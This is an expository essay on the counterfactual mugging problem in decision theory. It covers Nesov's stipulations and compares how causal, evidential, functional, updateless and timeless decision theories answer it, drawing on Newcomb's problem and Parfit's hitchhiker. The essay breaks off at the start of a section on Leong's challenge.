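# Counterfactual mugging: why some decision theorists pay and others refuse, and what the problem assumes the agent knows

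## The problem and what it stipulates

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. Vladimir Nesov posed it in a 2009 post, *Counterfactual Mugging*, on the discussion site LessWrong. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had things gone differently. In Nesov's story, the agent faces a demand for money that only such a claim could justify.

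A being called Omega tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega now asks the agent for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent is one that would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega can work out how the agent would respond to the request even if it never makes the request. The agent may pay or refuse, and then the meeting is over. The dollar figures stand for utility, a measure of how much the agent values an outcome, so the agent's wealth doesn't affect the problem.

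### The stipulations

Nesov fixes a number of further details, and most of them close off an easy way out.

The coin is fair in the sense that the agent, before hearing the result, would have given heads and tails equal odds. Omega may know more. One comment under the post describes an Omega that will toss the coin a thousand years from now, already foresees tails, and asks for the $100 today. Another commenter adds that Omega must not let its foreknowledge of the coin affect whether it offers the bet. This condition seems right, because the game would be much worse for the agent if Omega offered it only when it foresaw tails.

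In a postscript, Nesov also addresses readers who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some world. Such a reader might pay in order to enrich copies of herself in worlds where the coin landed heads. Nesov therefore asks the reader to assume that the coin gives the same result in nearly all worlds, so that paying would benefit few copies.

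The agent knows that Omega is honest. Omega does not use misleading wording, and it really did toss the coin and would have paid.

Omega can also tell what the agent would have done if the coin had landed tails. This prediction affects the outcome only on heads. On tails, Omega asks for the money whether or not the agent will pay. Some early commenters found the story contradictory because they mistakenly thought Omega was announcing that they would pay.

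The encounter happens only once. If Omega returned every week, paying today could be an investment in next week's toss, and the puzzle would mostly disappear. According to LessWrong's reference entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theory writer who took part in the original discussion, argued that an agent facing repeated rounds should pay for this reason.

The problem also stipulates that paying changes nothing else in reality. An everyday version from the comments shows why this condition matters. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets remain. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf. It loses, and Bob asks you for his hundred dollars back. Many people would pay him, but other commenters replied that you have a friendship with Bob to look after and may want similar favours from him in future. It is also unclear whether Bob would have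 kept the winnings if you were never going to reimburse him. In Nesov's story, there is no friendship or prospect of future favours, and the link between paying and winning is exact.

Finally, the agent learns of the game only after the toss. It hears the rules and the result together.

### Two calculations and a missing contract

The usual way to value a gamble is by its expected utility: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Nesov applies this from the point of view of someone who knows the rules of the game but has not yet seen the coin. If the agent is one that pays, its expected gain is

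0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

An agent that would refuse to pay has an expected gain of $0, because no money changes hands whichever way the coin lands.

After tails the sum is shorter. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

Both calculations are arithmetically correct. They use the same payoffs and the same rule for combining them, but the probability of heads is one half in the first and zero in the second. The disagreement over counterfactual mugging is about which of these probabilities an agent who has already seen tails should use when deciding whether to pay.

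The first calculation does not require Omega to be infallible. If Omega reads both payers and refusers correctly with probability q, then before the toss being a payer is worth 0.5 × q × $10,000 − $50, while being a refuser is worth 0.5 × (1 − q) × $10,000, because Omega sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. Paying has the higher expected value when q exceeds 0.505. The coin does not have to be fair either. With a perfect Omega, paying has the higher expected value as long as the probability of heads is above 1 in 101. The second calculation does not depend on Omega's accuracy at all, since an agent who pays after tails loses $100 however accurate Omega is.

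An agent warned in advance could have precommitted, that is, taken a step that makes a later choice certain or penalizes departing from it. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and the agent refuses. After seeing tails, the agent must then choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so it pays without any unusual reasoning. Signing the contract before the toss is worthwhile because it secures the gamble worth $4,950.

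According to LessWrong's entry, there is general agreement that an agent able to precommit should do so, and the dispute is entirely about an agent that did not. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing about a related problem, gives a reason to separate the two cases. Committing oneself in this sense turns one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan, rather than an agent that decides based on what it knows and wants at the time. So even if signing a contract on Monday is wise, that does not directly show what an agent without a contract should choose on Tuesday.

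Nesov's last stipulation rules out the contract, because the agent had not heard of Omega when it could still have signed one. The agent must decide by its own reasoning about a coin that has already landed.

### Acts, policies and two theories of choice

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Updating means replacing those probabilities with new ones that reflect the evidence. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, an agent that learns A for certain should set its new probability for any claim equal to its old probability for that claim given A. *Learning ‘If’* (McNamara, 2024) lists this rule among the core commitments of the Bayesian view of belief. An agent that knew Omega's rules in advance would start with a probability of one half for tails. Since Omega makes its request only on tails, the probability of tails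 given the request is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, which is 1, so the agent's updated probability for heads is 0.

An act is something the agent does on a particular occasion, such as handing over $100. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does for each thing it might observe. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe two procedures for choosing. An agent can observe first and then look for the best act, or it can look for the best policy and then apply it to whatever it observes. They note that the two procedures often give the same answer, since responding to what one has learned is usually the best policy. In counterfactual mugging, the procedures give different answers. The agent chooses only when Omega asks for the money, so there are just two policies to compare, "pay if Omega asks" and "refuse if Omega asks". The policy of paying is worth $4,950 by the prior,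 but the act of paying is worth −$100 once the agent knows the coin landed tails.

Decision theorists call an agent updateful if it chooses the act with the best expected result given everything it has observed. An updateless agent chooses the policy with the best expected result under its prior and follows it whatever it observes.

The two best-known theories of rational choice are both updateful in their usual forms. Causal decision theory (CDT) directs an agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) directs it to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the quantity that an agent should maximise in a form that covers both:

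EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o).

Here a is an act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of o, and x is everything the agent has observed. The term P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does a, having observed x. The theories disagree about what kind of supposition this is. A follower of EDT supposes an act by conditioning on it. Fusco describes this as estimating the act's utility as if the agent were to learn that she had performed it. A follower of CDT supposes that she intervenes to perform the act, and lets only the act's effects change with it.

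When Omega asks for $100 after the coin lands tails, followers of CDT and EDT both refuse. Followers of CDT refuse because paying would cause them to lose $100 and cause nothing else of value. Followers of EDT refuse because they already know the coin landed tails, so paying would be evidence that they will be $100 poorer but not that they will receive $10,000. Their agreement is a little surprising, because they disagree about Newcomb's problem, the most famous problem involving a predictor.

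### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

That problem is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in a 1969 essay, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

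An agent following EDT takes one box, because the opaque box is 99% likely to be full given that choice. Its expected total is then $990,000, compared with $11,000 given that it takes both. An agent following CDT takes both, because its choice cannot alter what is in the opaque box, and two boxes hold $1,000 more than one whatever the contents. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) generalises this result, showing that if the predictor does better than blind guessing, EDT favours one-boxing when the prize in the opaque box is large enough, while CDT favours two-boxing however large the prize is.

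David Lewis charged that EDT here amounts to an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) question this charge in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, since an agent estimating what it would get from an act has reason to consider only the worlds in which it performs that act. Both camps can agree that agents who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while those who take two usually leave with a thousand.

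In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem that originated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in a desert. A driver offers to take the agent to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and give it to her. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying in the desert is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once the agent is safely in the city, followers of CDT and EDT both decline to pay. The CDT agent declines because paying no longer causes anything good, and the EDT agent declines because it already knows the rescue succeeded, so being $1,000 poorer is simply bad news. An agent that can foresee its own refusal cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver almost always leaves it behind. Counterfactual mugging has a similar structure. In both problems, the agent learns something that makes paying look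 pointless (that it has reached the city, or that the coin landed tails), but beforehand it would have wanted to be an agent that pays.

The problems differ in whether the agent that gives up the money also receives the benefit. An agent that leaves the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem will probably find a million dollars in its box. An agent that pays the driver is alive in the city, which few agents that would refuse to pay ever reach. An agent that pays Omega after tails is $100 poorer and never gets anything in return, because Omega would have paid the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads.

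The researcher Abram Demski names this difference in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In an all-upside case, updateless reasoning benefits the agent in its actual situation, whereas in a mixed-upside case the gains go to other possible selves that the deciding agent no longer believes exist. Demski's all-upside example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can compute the prediction before choosing, and his mixed-upside example is counterfactual mugging. LessWrong's entry extends the distinction by contrasting counterfactual mugging with Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker.

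The hitchhiker problem doesn't fit the all-upside label neatly. An agent already at the cash machine loses $1,000 by paying, and it could keep both its life and its money if the driver had somehow mispredicted it. A comment on Demski's post suggests a better distinction. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that chooses differently can rule out the world in which it is making the choice. The same is nearly true of a hitchhiker who would refuse, but an agent facing Omega after tails is there whatever it decides. Demski accepted the point and restated his distinction. All-upside choices rule out possible worlds in a way that is sure to be an improvement, while mixed-upside choices do so as a gamble. He stresses that whether the gamble is a good one depends entirely on the agent's prior. An advocate of paying Omega therefore has more to prove than an advocate of paying the driver, because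 she cannot show that the payer does better than the refuser in the world they share.

### Whether to pay, and whether to believe

Nesov asked his readers whether the agent should pay if every stipulation holds and the agent knows it. Most of the arguments over counterfactual mugging are about this question. It is a fair question even if nobody will ever meet Omega, just as a question about a frictionless pulley is fair in a physics class.

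Whether an agent could ever be in a position to believe the stipulations is a separate question. One early commenter granted that the problem supposes certainty about Omega's trustworthiness but saw "no way of reaching that epistemological state". Newcomb's problem raises a similar difficulty. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) tries to imagine a version that could be run without magic. One of its conditions is that participants believe, to a specified probability, that the predictor predicted their choice correctly. They must believe this after choosing and before the boxes open, even given what they privately know about their own deliberations.

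Counterfactual mugging adds a difficulty about timing. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 to someone who knows Omega's rules but does not yet know how the coin landed. In Nesov's story the agent is never in that position, because it first hears of Omega after the coin has landed. Another commenter described the worry as a mismatch between being told about the game before the result is known and being told about it afterwards. The agent can still work out what it would have wanted to do if it had known the rules in advance. But as far as the story goes, it had no reason before the toss to prepare for Omega rather than for some other being with different rules.

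## The case for paying: choose the policy, then follow it

People who would pay Omega and people who would refuse agree on nearly all the facts, including that the coin landed tails, that paying means losing $100, and that no reward will follow. They disagree about how an agent in that position should choose. Those who would pay think it should choose updatelessly, using its prior, which is the set of probabilities it held before learning how the coin landed.

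### The rule and how it applies

Suppose an agent has a list of the ways the world might be. It gives each world w a prior probability P(w). For each policy π, it can also work out U(w, π), the utility it would get if w were the actual world and it followed π. An updateless agent chooses the policy that maximises

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π).

The sum runs over every world on the list, including worlds that the agent's later observations rule out.

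In counterfactual mugging, the worlds are heads and tails, each with a weight of one half. The weighted sum of the payoffs is $4,950 for "pay if Omega asks" and $0 for "refuse if Omega asks", so the agent chooses the policy of paying. When Omega asks, the agent follows that policy and hands over $100. The agent uses the request only to determine which part of the policy to carry out, not to change the weight on heads.

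The agent can pay and still accept that the coin landed tails. Suppose a bystander, who predicts nothing, offers it a side bet on how the coin landed. Its best policy is to bet on tails whenever Omega has asked for money, because Omega asks only if the coin landed tails.

The side bet also shows why choosing policies and updating usually lead to the same act. Often the agent's utility in a world depends only on how it responds to what it observes in that world. The sum then splits into parts, one for each observation, and the agent can maximise each part on its own. Updating multiplies all the probabilities within a part by the same factor, so it doesn't change which act is best. In the mugging, the sum does not split this way, because the agent's utility on heads depends on how it would respond to a request that it hears only on tails. Omega's prediction links the two branches, but an agent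 that updates on tails leaves the heads branch out of its calculation.

Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason to prefer policy selection. An agent that selects policies can always imitate an agent that updates, because "do whatever looks best after updating" is one of the available policies, but an updating agent can't always do the reverse. Judged by the prior, the best policy is therefore never worse than updating and is sometimes better.

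The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it scores both agents using the prior probabilities. A refuser who has seen tails does not accept that those probabilities are still the right standard, so the payer needs a further argument for continuing to use them after the toss.

### From Gauthier to functional decision theory

The idea of choosing whole policies is older than Nesov's puzzle. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who advocated it in 1994, and to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who applied it to an infinite decision problem in 2004. Wei Dai made it part of updateless decision theory (UDT), which he proposed on LessWrong in August 2009, a few months after Nesov's post. Christopher Meacham published a similar procedure in 2010.

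Soares and Fallenstein illustrate policy selection with a case of blackmail. A researcher can perfectly predict what a stock-trading program will do. The researcher also has a virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million. Once the researcher deploys it, only a $100 million payment from the program will stop it. The researcher will deploy the virus only if quite sure that the program will pay.

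A program that decides after the virus is out will pay, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. A program that selects policies will choose to refuse blackmail. The policy of paying is worth −$100 million, while the policy of refusing is worth $0 because the researcher then leaves the program alone. So the rule that makes an agent pay Omega also makes it refuse to pay a blackmailer.

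The blackmail is an all-upside case under Demski's distinction. With a perfect predictor, an agent that would refuse never faces the virus, so it never loses anything by its policy. Soares and Fallenstein claim that agents using policy selection outperform agents that update whenever the two methods differ. In the mugging, a mixed-upside case, they do better only on average over the two branches.

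UDT also contains a second idea, about what an agent's choice affects. Suppose two identical programs must each cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent following CDT reasons that its choice does not cause its twin's choice. If the twin cooperates with probability p, defecting is worth 2p + 1 and cooperating is worth 2p, so the agent defects. The twin reasons the same way, and both get 1. An agent following UDT instead imagines its algorithm producing a different output everywhere the algorithm runs. Both programs then cooperate and get 2. Soares and Fallenstein write that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn discovered this idea independently.

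In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. It counts the results that come through every physical system that computes or predicts the function. They compare such systems to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other. An accurate prediction of an agent's choice is tied to that choice in a similar way.

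### Two changes, both of them necessary

UDT and FDT both differ from CDT in more than one way. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) provides a way to find out which difference makes an agent pay Omega.

A causal graph represents each variable in a problem as a node and each direct causal influence as an arrow. A mechanised causal graph adds a second node for each variable, which represents the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. For an agent's decision, this mechanism is the agent's decision rule. The predictor makes its forecast before the agent decides, but the rule is already in place at that point, and the forecast depends on it.

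In this notation, an agent following CDT chooses the decision d that maximises

E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs].

This is the utility it expects if it intervenes to set its decision D to d, given what it has observed. An updateless agent that reasons causally chooses the rule r that maximises

E[U | do(R = r)],

where R is its decision rule and the observation no longer appears. (MacDermott and colleagues write R as a D with a tilde.)

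The two expressions differ in two places. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent must make both changes to act as it would ideally have precommitted to act. It must choose its rule instead of its act and stop conditioning on its observation. They test the idea on a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money there, would take only that box.

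The same analysis applies to the mugging. The table compares the expected utility of paying and refusing for each combination of the two changes.

| | Conditions on tails | Does not condition on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the act | Paying is worse by $100 | Paying is worse by $50 |
| Chooses the decision rule | Paying is worse by $100 | Paying is better by $4,950 |

An agent pays only if it chooses a rule rather than a single act and also stops conditioning on tails. If it chooses a rule but still conditions on tails, the rule affects what Omega would have predicted, but that prediction matters only on heads, which now has probability zero. If it stops conditioning but still chooses only its act, heads has probability one half again, but intervening on the act doesn't change the rule or Omega's prediction. Paying then costs $100 in half the cases and gains nothing in the other half.

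The analysis also suggests that an advocate of paying Omega does not need most of FDT. MacDermott and colleagues compare evidential, causal and functional theories, each in an updateful and an updateless version. In the transparent-box problem, all three updateless versions leave the $1,000 behind and all three updateful versions take it, so FDT's special account of what a choice affects makes no difference. That account does matter when an agent plays against its twin, since an updateless agent that reasons causally still defects.

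As in the transparent-box problem, the rule that Omega reads is an ordinary cause of what Omega predicts. The case for paying therefore doesn't depend on knowing how the world would differ if a mathematical function had a different output. Nobody yet has a satisfactory account of that, and Yudkowsky and Soares call working out such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

### What FDT implies in the mugging

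Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss counterfactual mugging in their paper on FDT, so readers have to work out for themselves whether FDT says to pay. The answer depends on whether the agent updates its probabilities before applying FDT.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal definition, the agent intervenes on the output of its decision procedure for a particular observation x. A new observation changes which output the agent considers, but does not change its probabilities. When Omega asks for $100, the agent therefore considers what its procedure outputs for the input "Omega asks", still giving heads a probability of one half. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of $0, so the agent pays.

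Elsewhere in the paper, they describe an agent's model of the world more loosely, allowing that it may be a probability distribution "updated on her observations thus far". An agent that starts from such a model already gives heads a probability of zero. If it imagines a different output, it also imagines a different prediction by Omega, but only in the heads branch, which has no weight, so it refuses to pay. MacDermott and colleagues call the theory this agent follows updateful FDT, and believe it had not appeared in the literature before.

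The formal definition is almost certainly what Yudkowsky and Soares intend. In their analysis of the transparent-box problem, the FDT agent takes only the second box even though she can see the million inside it. They explain that she does not condition on what she sees, so her calculation still includes the possibility that the box is empty. They would prefer the agent to choose a whole policy, but they expect this refinement to matter only in problems with several agents. In the mugging, only one observation calls for a choice, so choosing an output for that observation amounts to choosing a policy.

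### Precommitting and doing

An agent that has seen tails still needs a reason to keep to the policy that looked best by its prior. MBlume, a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging*, offered one. For a rational agent, MBlume argued, "what would you do in this situation?" and "what would you like to precommit to doing in it?" should be the same question. An agent that could sign a contract in advance would bind itself to pay, so on this view it should also pay without a contract.

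Yudkowsky and Soares defend the same idea. They argue that precommitments take foresight and can use up resources, while an agent that predictably acts as if it had made them gets the benefit without having to make them. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the expected payoffs for the transparent-box problem. An updateful agent can expect about $11,000, while an agent that binds itself to leave the $1,000 whenever it sees the million can expect $990,010. An agent that never bound itself, but acts as it would have wanted to bind itself, can expect the same $990,010.

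Another argument from the discussion under Nesov's post appeals to regret. If Omega told you that the coin had landed heads, and that you would now have $10,000 if you were someone who pays on tails, you would surely wish you were. But one commenter noticed that a terrible bet can produce the same regret. Suppose Omega asks for $10,000 on tails and gives payers $100 on heads. On heads, a refuser misses out on $100 and may wish it had been a payer, even though payers lose $4,950 on average. So regret is a poor guide unless the agent also weighs the branch in which it would have had to pay, which requires the prior.

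MBlume also had trouble turning the idea into a rule. Under the first version, an agent would do whatever its past self would have precommitted to, given perfect knowledge and the agent's present preferences. But MBlume noticed that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known the coin would land tails, and so would have committed to refusing. MBlume then suggested asking whether the past self could have learned some true fact that would have led it to precommit.

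MBlume's principle doesn't seem to solve the problem. The past self would have committed to paying if it had learned only the rules of Omega's game, but to refusing if it had also learned the result. Another commenter asked which information the agent should judge from, and thought the most natural choice was the information it actually has. Advocates of policy selection choose a standpoint from which the agent knows the rules but not the result. The principle does not by itself give a reason to prefer that standpoint.

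Consistency alone does not favour paying either. Nesov replied to MBlume that an agent's plan for a situation should match what it does there, whichever decision is the right one. An agent that plans to refuse and then refuses meets this condition, though it passes up a gamble worth $4,950 on average. The payer objects to an agent that would approve of paying before the toss but refuses to pay after it.

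Yudkowsky and Soares support the precommitment argument with an argument about the value of information. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off. But an updateful agent that knew Omega's rules in advance would expect to be worse off if it learned how the coin landed before answering. If it had to answer first, it would agree to pay, for an expected gain of $4,950. If it learned the result first, it would refuse to pay on tails and so receive nothing on heads, for an expected gain of zero. It should therefore be willing to spend up to $4,950 to avoid learning the result until it has answered. An updateless agent has no reason to spend anything, because it would give the same answer either way.

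A refuser can reply that the harm comes from Omega's ability to foresee how she would use the information, not from the information itself. Unsurprisingly, a person can lose out when others know she will be well informed. This reply seems fair, but she still has to accept that, in a world with good predictors, she would sometimes pay to avoid learning something.

### Would a refuser rewrite itself?

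Yudkowsky gave a different argument in the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*. He was working on AI systems that could modify their own programs and wanted a decision theory that such a system would keep. He argued that any agent that refuses to pay in situations like this one will modify itself to pay. He concluded that the agent's original theory is unstable under reflection, meaning that an agent using the theory to assess its own way of deciding would replace the theory.

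Suppose an updateful agent learns that Omega will visit tomorrow and toss the coin then. The agent can expect to gain $0 from the visit with its present program, and $4,950 with a program that pays on tails. Rewriting itself today would cause Omega to find the better program tomorrow, so by its own theory the agent should rewrite itself. Yudkowsky and Soares later made this into a general test, expecting an agent that follows the correct decision theory to endorse using it. CDT fails this test.

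Refusers reply by examining exactly what the agent would write. Suppose the coin has landed tails and Omega is already asking for $100. The agent could adopt the program "pay whenever Omega asks" or the program "pay whenever Omega asks about a coin tossed after this moment". Both do equally well on future visits, but the broader one costs the agent $100 today. An updateful agent therefore prefers the narrower program and keeps its money. It then has no reason to rewrite itself again, because it will judge later muggings by the prior it held when it adopted the program. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a refuser would arrange to pay in future, which is compatible with refusing now.

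Soares and Fallenstein describe the same pattern in general terms. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time t will adopt a program that does well in problems beginning after t but still does badly in problems that began earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this result and consider such inconsistency over time rational.

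Soares and Fallenstein think the cut-off at time t is a serious flaw. They imagine a blackmailer who copied the agent's original program before the agent could change it. Omega could do the same by copying the agent's program on Monday, before the agent has a chance to rewrite itself on Tuesday, and tossing the coin on Wednesday. Omega would use Monday's copy to work out what the agent will eventually do if asked, including how it will use its chance on Tuesday.

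On Tuesday, an agent following CDT reasons that nothing it does now can affect a copy made the day before. As it sees things, becoming a payer would only cost it $100 if the coin landed tails, so it leaves its program alone. Omega has foreseen this, and the agent goes into Wednesday with an expected gain of $0 instead of $4,950. The agent can't defend its choice by saying it knows the coin landed tails, because nobody has tossed the coin yet.

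This is a strong objection to CDT but a weaker objection to refusing to pay. An agent that followed EDT would treat rewriting itself on Tuesday as evidence of what Omega had found in Monday's copy, so it would rewrite itself in time. But it would still refuse if it first heard of the game after the coin had landed tails.

The payer can also point out that most people who think about counterfactual mugging have not yet met Omega. Any mugging they face is still in the future, so by their own present standards they would do best to become people who pay. This seems right, but it applies only to those who consider the matter beforehand, and Nesov's agent has never heard of Omega's game. A resolution is also less binding than a rewritten program. One commenter under Nesov's post objected that people respond differently to a situation when it is near than when it is far off, so their predictions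 about their own choices are unreliable. Someone who sincerely resolved to pay might still change her mind when Omega asks for the $100.

### A card game without Omega

The mugging is hard to take seriously partly because it involves Omega, a being that reads minds and offers strange deals. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game with a similar structure but no such being.

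Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. She may show it to Bob or keep it hidden. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants Bob to think the card is low. Bob's own payoff gives him a reason to state his true probability. He can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks. They play only once.

Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it and Bob expects her to hide either card, he says one half and she loses 25 cents. If she considers only the card in her hand, she should show it.

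But if Alice is someone who shows low cards, Bob can tell that a hidden card is high. He then says 1 and she loses a whole dollar. Her average loss under each policy is

show a low card, hide a high card: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents;

always hide the card: 0.5 × $0.25 + 0.5 × $0.25 = 25 cents.

Showing a low card only some of the time doesn't help. If Alice shows it with probability s and Bob knows this, her average loss is 1 ÷ (2(2 − s)) dollars, which rises with s, from 25 cents when s is 0 to 50 cents when s is 1.

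A low card corresponds to tails. When Alice hides one, she gives up 25 cents because the same policy would have saved her 75 cents if she had drawn a high card, even though she knows she didn't. Ordinary secrecy often works like this. If a press officer denied every false rumour and declined to comment only on the true ones, reporters could tell which were true, so she declines to comment on all of them. She also has a reason that Alice lacks, because she will face the same reporters again.

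The game replaces Omega with Bob, who is merely shrewd, but it still depends on his ability to predict Alice. If he would say one half about any hidden card, no matter how she tended to play, Alice could show her low cards and hide her high ones, losing only 12.5 cents on average. Unlike Nesov's agent, Alice also learns the rules before she draws, so she can decide to hide her card before she knows whether it is high or low.

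## The case for refusing: act on what you now know

An agent who refuses to pay Omega can argue that the coin landed tails, so paying would cost her $100 and bring nothing back. She can agree that payers do better on average across heads and tails, and that she would gladly have signed a contract to pay if someone had offered her one before the toss. But she denies that either fact gives her a reason to pay now.

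### CDT and EDT change their answers together

Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse after tails, even though the theories tend to disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Paying is such an act, because it is evidence that Omega would have predicted payment. But after tails the agent receives nothing regardless of what Omega would have predicted, so it no longer matters whether paying causes the prediction or is only evidence of it.

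Suppose the agent hears the rules before the toss and has to choose a policy, which Omega will then read. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 under CDT, because choosing it would cause Omega to predict payment, and the same amount under EDT, because choosing it would be evidence that Omega will predict payment. Followers of both theories therefore choose to be payers. Only the agent's probability for heads changes between this choice and the later refusal, falling from one half to zero. The dispute over Nesov's puzzle is about that change, not about whether to use causal or evidential reasoning.

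The two theories can give different answers before the toss if Omega has already copied the agent's program, but they give the same answer once the agent knows the coin landed tails.

The blackmail case has the same split between act and policy, but with paying and refusing reversed. Soares and Fallenstein point out that under CDT, a program should pay once the virus is out, but a programmer should build programs that refuse.

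### Why timeless decision theory gave no clear answer

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) was a forerunner of FDT. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he summarised it as choosing as though one controlled the output of the abstract computation one carries out, wherever that computation runs. A TDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's forecast depends on the same computation. The same reasoning might seem to imply that the agent should pay Omega.

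In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a post about problems he could not solve, Yudkowsky gave a version of the mugging with heads and tails swapped and stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. He thought paying was the only answer an agent would still endorse after reflecting on its own way of deciding, but he had no general theory that produced this answer. When Omega asks for the $1,000, the agent knows how the coin landed and so knows it will not get the $1,000,000. Yudkowsky wanted the agent to decide as if it did not know how the coin landed, and then act on that decision. He had no formal account of how a choice made in one state of knowledge could depend on the choice the agent would make in another.

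His formula for TDT shows where the difficulty lies. The agent chooses the act A that maximises

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and the boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would follow". As in FDT, the agent imagines its computation having a different output, but it also conditions on what it knows about the rest of the universe. If it knows the coin landed tails, it refuses, as an agent following updateful FDT does.

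However, it isn't certain that the coin belongs in "rest of universe". When a reader asked for a plain yes or no, a reply in *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* (2010) called TDT underspecified. According to the reply, Nesov claimed that one could set the theory up by hand to pay, while others were sceptical. Nesov's idea was that the agent might reconstruct the alternative in which the coin landed heads and Omega is deciding whether to give it $10,000. This would work only because whoever set up the problem had kept the heads branch in the calculation after the agent learned that the coin landed tails, so in effect the agent would have stopped updating.

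Wei Dai took that step openly in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where he introduced UDT and noted that it does no explicit Bayesian updating. Counterfactual mugging was his first example. Within a week, Yudkowsky wrote that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems.

Another commenter in the 2010 discussion thought it would be strange for a timeless theory to refuse, and did not see why the passage of time should stop a timeless agent from winning. If the agent pays, its past self expects $4,950 and its present self expects −$100. If it refuses, both expect nothing. A refuser would answer that the agent's expectation changed because it learned how the coin landed, not merely because time passed.

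### Commitments, information and promises

MBlume's argument for paying treats "what would you do?" and "what would you like to precommit to doing?" as the same question. The refuser thinks they differ because they concern acts with different effects. Signing a contract before the toss causes Omega to predict payment, which is worth $10,000 if the coin lands heads. Handing over $100 after tails leaves the agent $100 poorer.

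The agent is comparable to a homeowner who would have been wise to insure her house last year but had never heard of the insurer. The year passed without a fire, so she has no reason to send the insurer last year's premium now, even though she would have bought the insurance if she had known about it.

The payer will object that this insurer would not have paid out after a fire, while Omega would have given a payer $10,000 on heads. A better comparison would be an insurer that covers anyone it foresees would send the premium after a year without a fire. Some homeowners would then have been covered, and only because they are people who send the premium. This fairer comparison clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because the refuser can still say that sending the premium buys nothing once the year is over.

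The refuser's second argument is that her present self knows everything her past self would have known about the game, and also knows how the coin landed. People usually think it sensible to revise a plan in light of what they learn. For example, someone who sets out for the shops and learns that they are closed should go home.

But a sensible shopper plans to go to the shops only if they are open, so turning back when they are closed is part of the plan. The policy of paying Omega also covers the case where the agent learns that the coin landed tails, and in that case the agent pays. The payer can therefore argue that the agent has learned nothing its best plan failed to anticipate. Unlike the shopper who turns back, an agent who refuses to pay is abandoning a plan it would have approved in advance.

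This reply weakens the appeal to information, but the refuser can answer that the plan was attractive because accepting a loss on tails secured a gain on heads. She approved of that trade before the toss, but she need not approve of the loss by itself once she knows the gain will never come.

She can also point out that, unlike the agent in Parfit's hitchhiker, she made no promise. That agent tells the driver it will pay, and many people think it should keep its word even if it no longer benefits from doing so. Someone who feels that she owes Omega the $100 may be carrying over an obligation from ordinary gambles, which people have usually agreed to join. A payer can accept this and still conclude that she should pay, because her argument rests on the expected value of a policy, not on a debt. But she then can't use our intuitions about keeping promises to support that conclusion.

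### Leong's challenge

In 2019, Chris Leong challenged LessWrong readers to explain why anyone should pay. He leaned towards paying, but thought that the usual reasons for it failed and that it was harder to justify than it looked.

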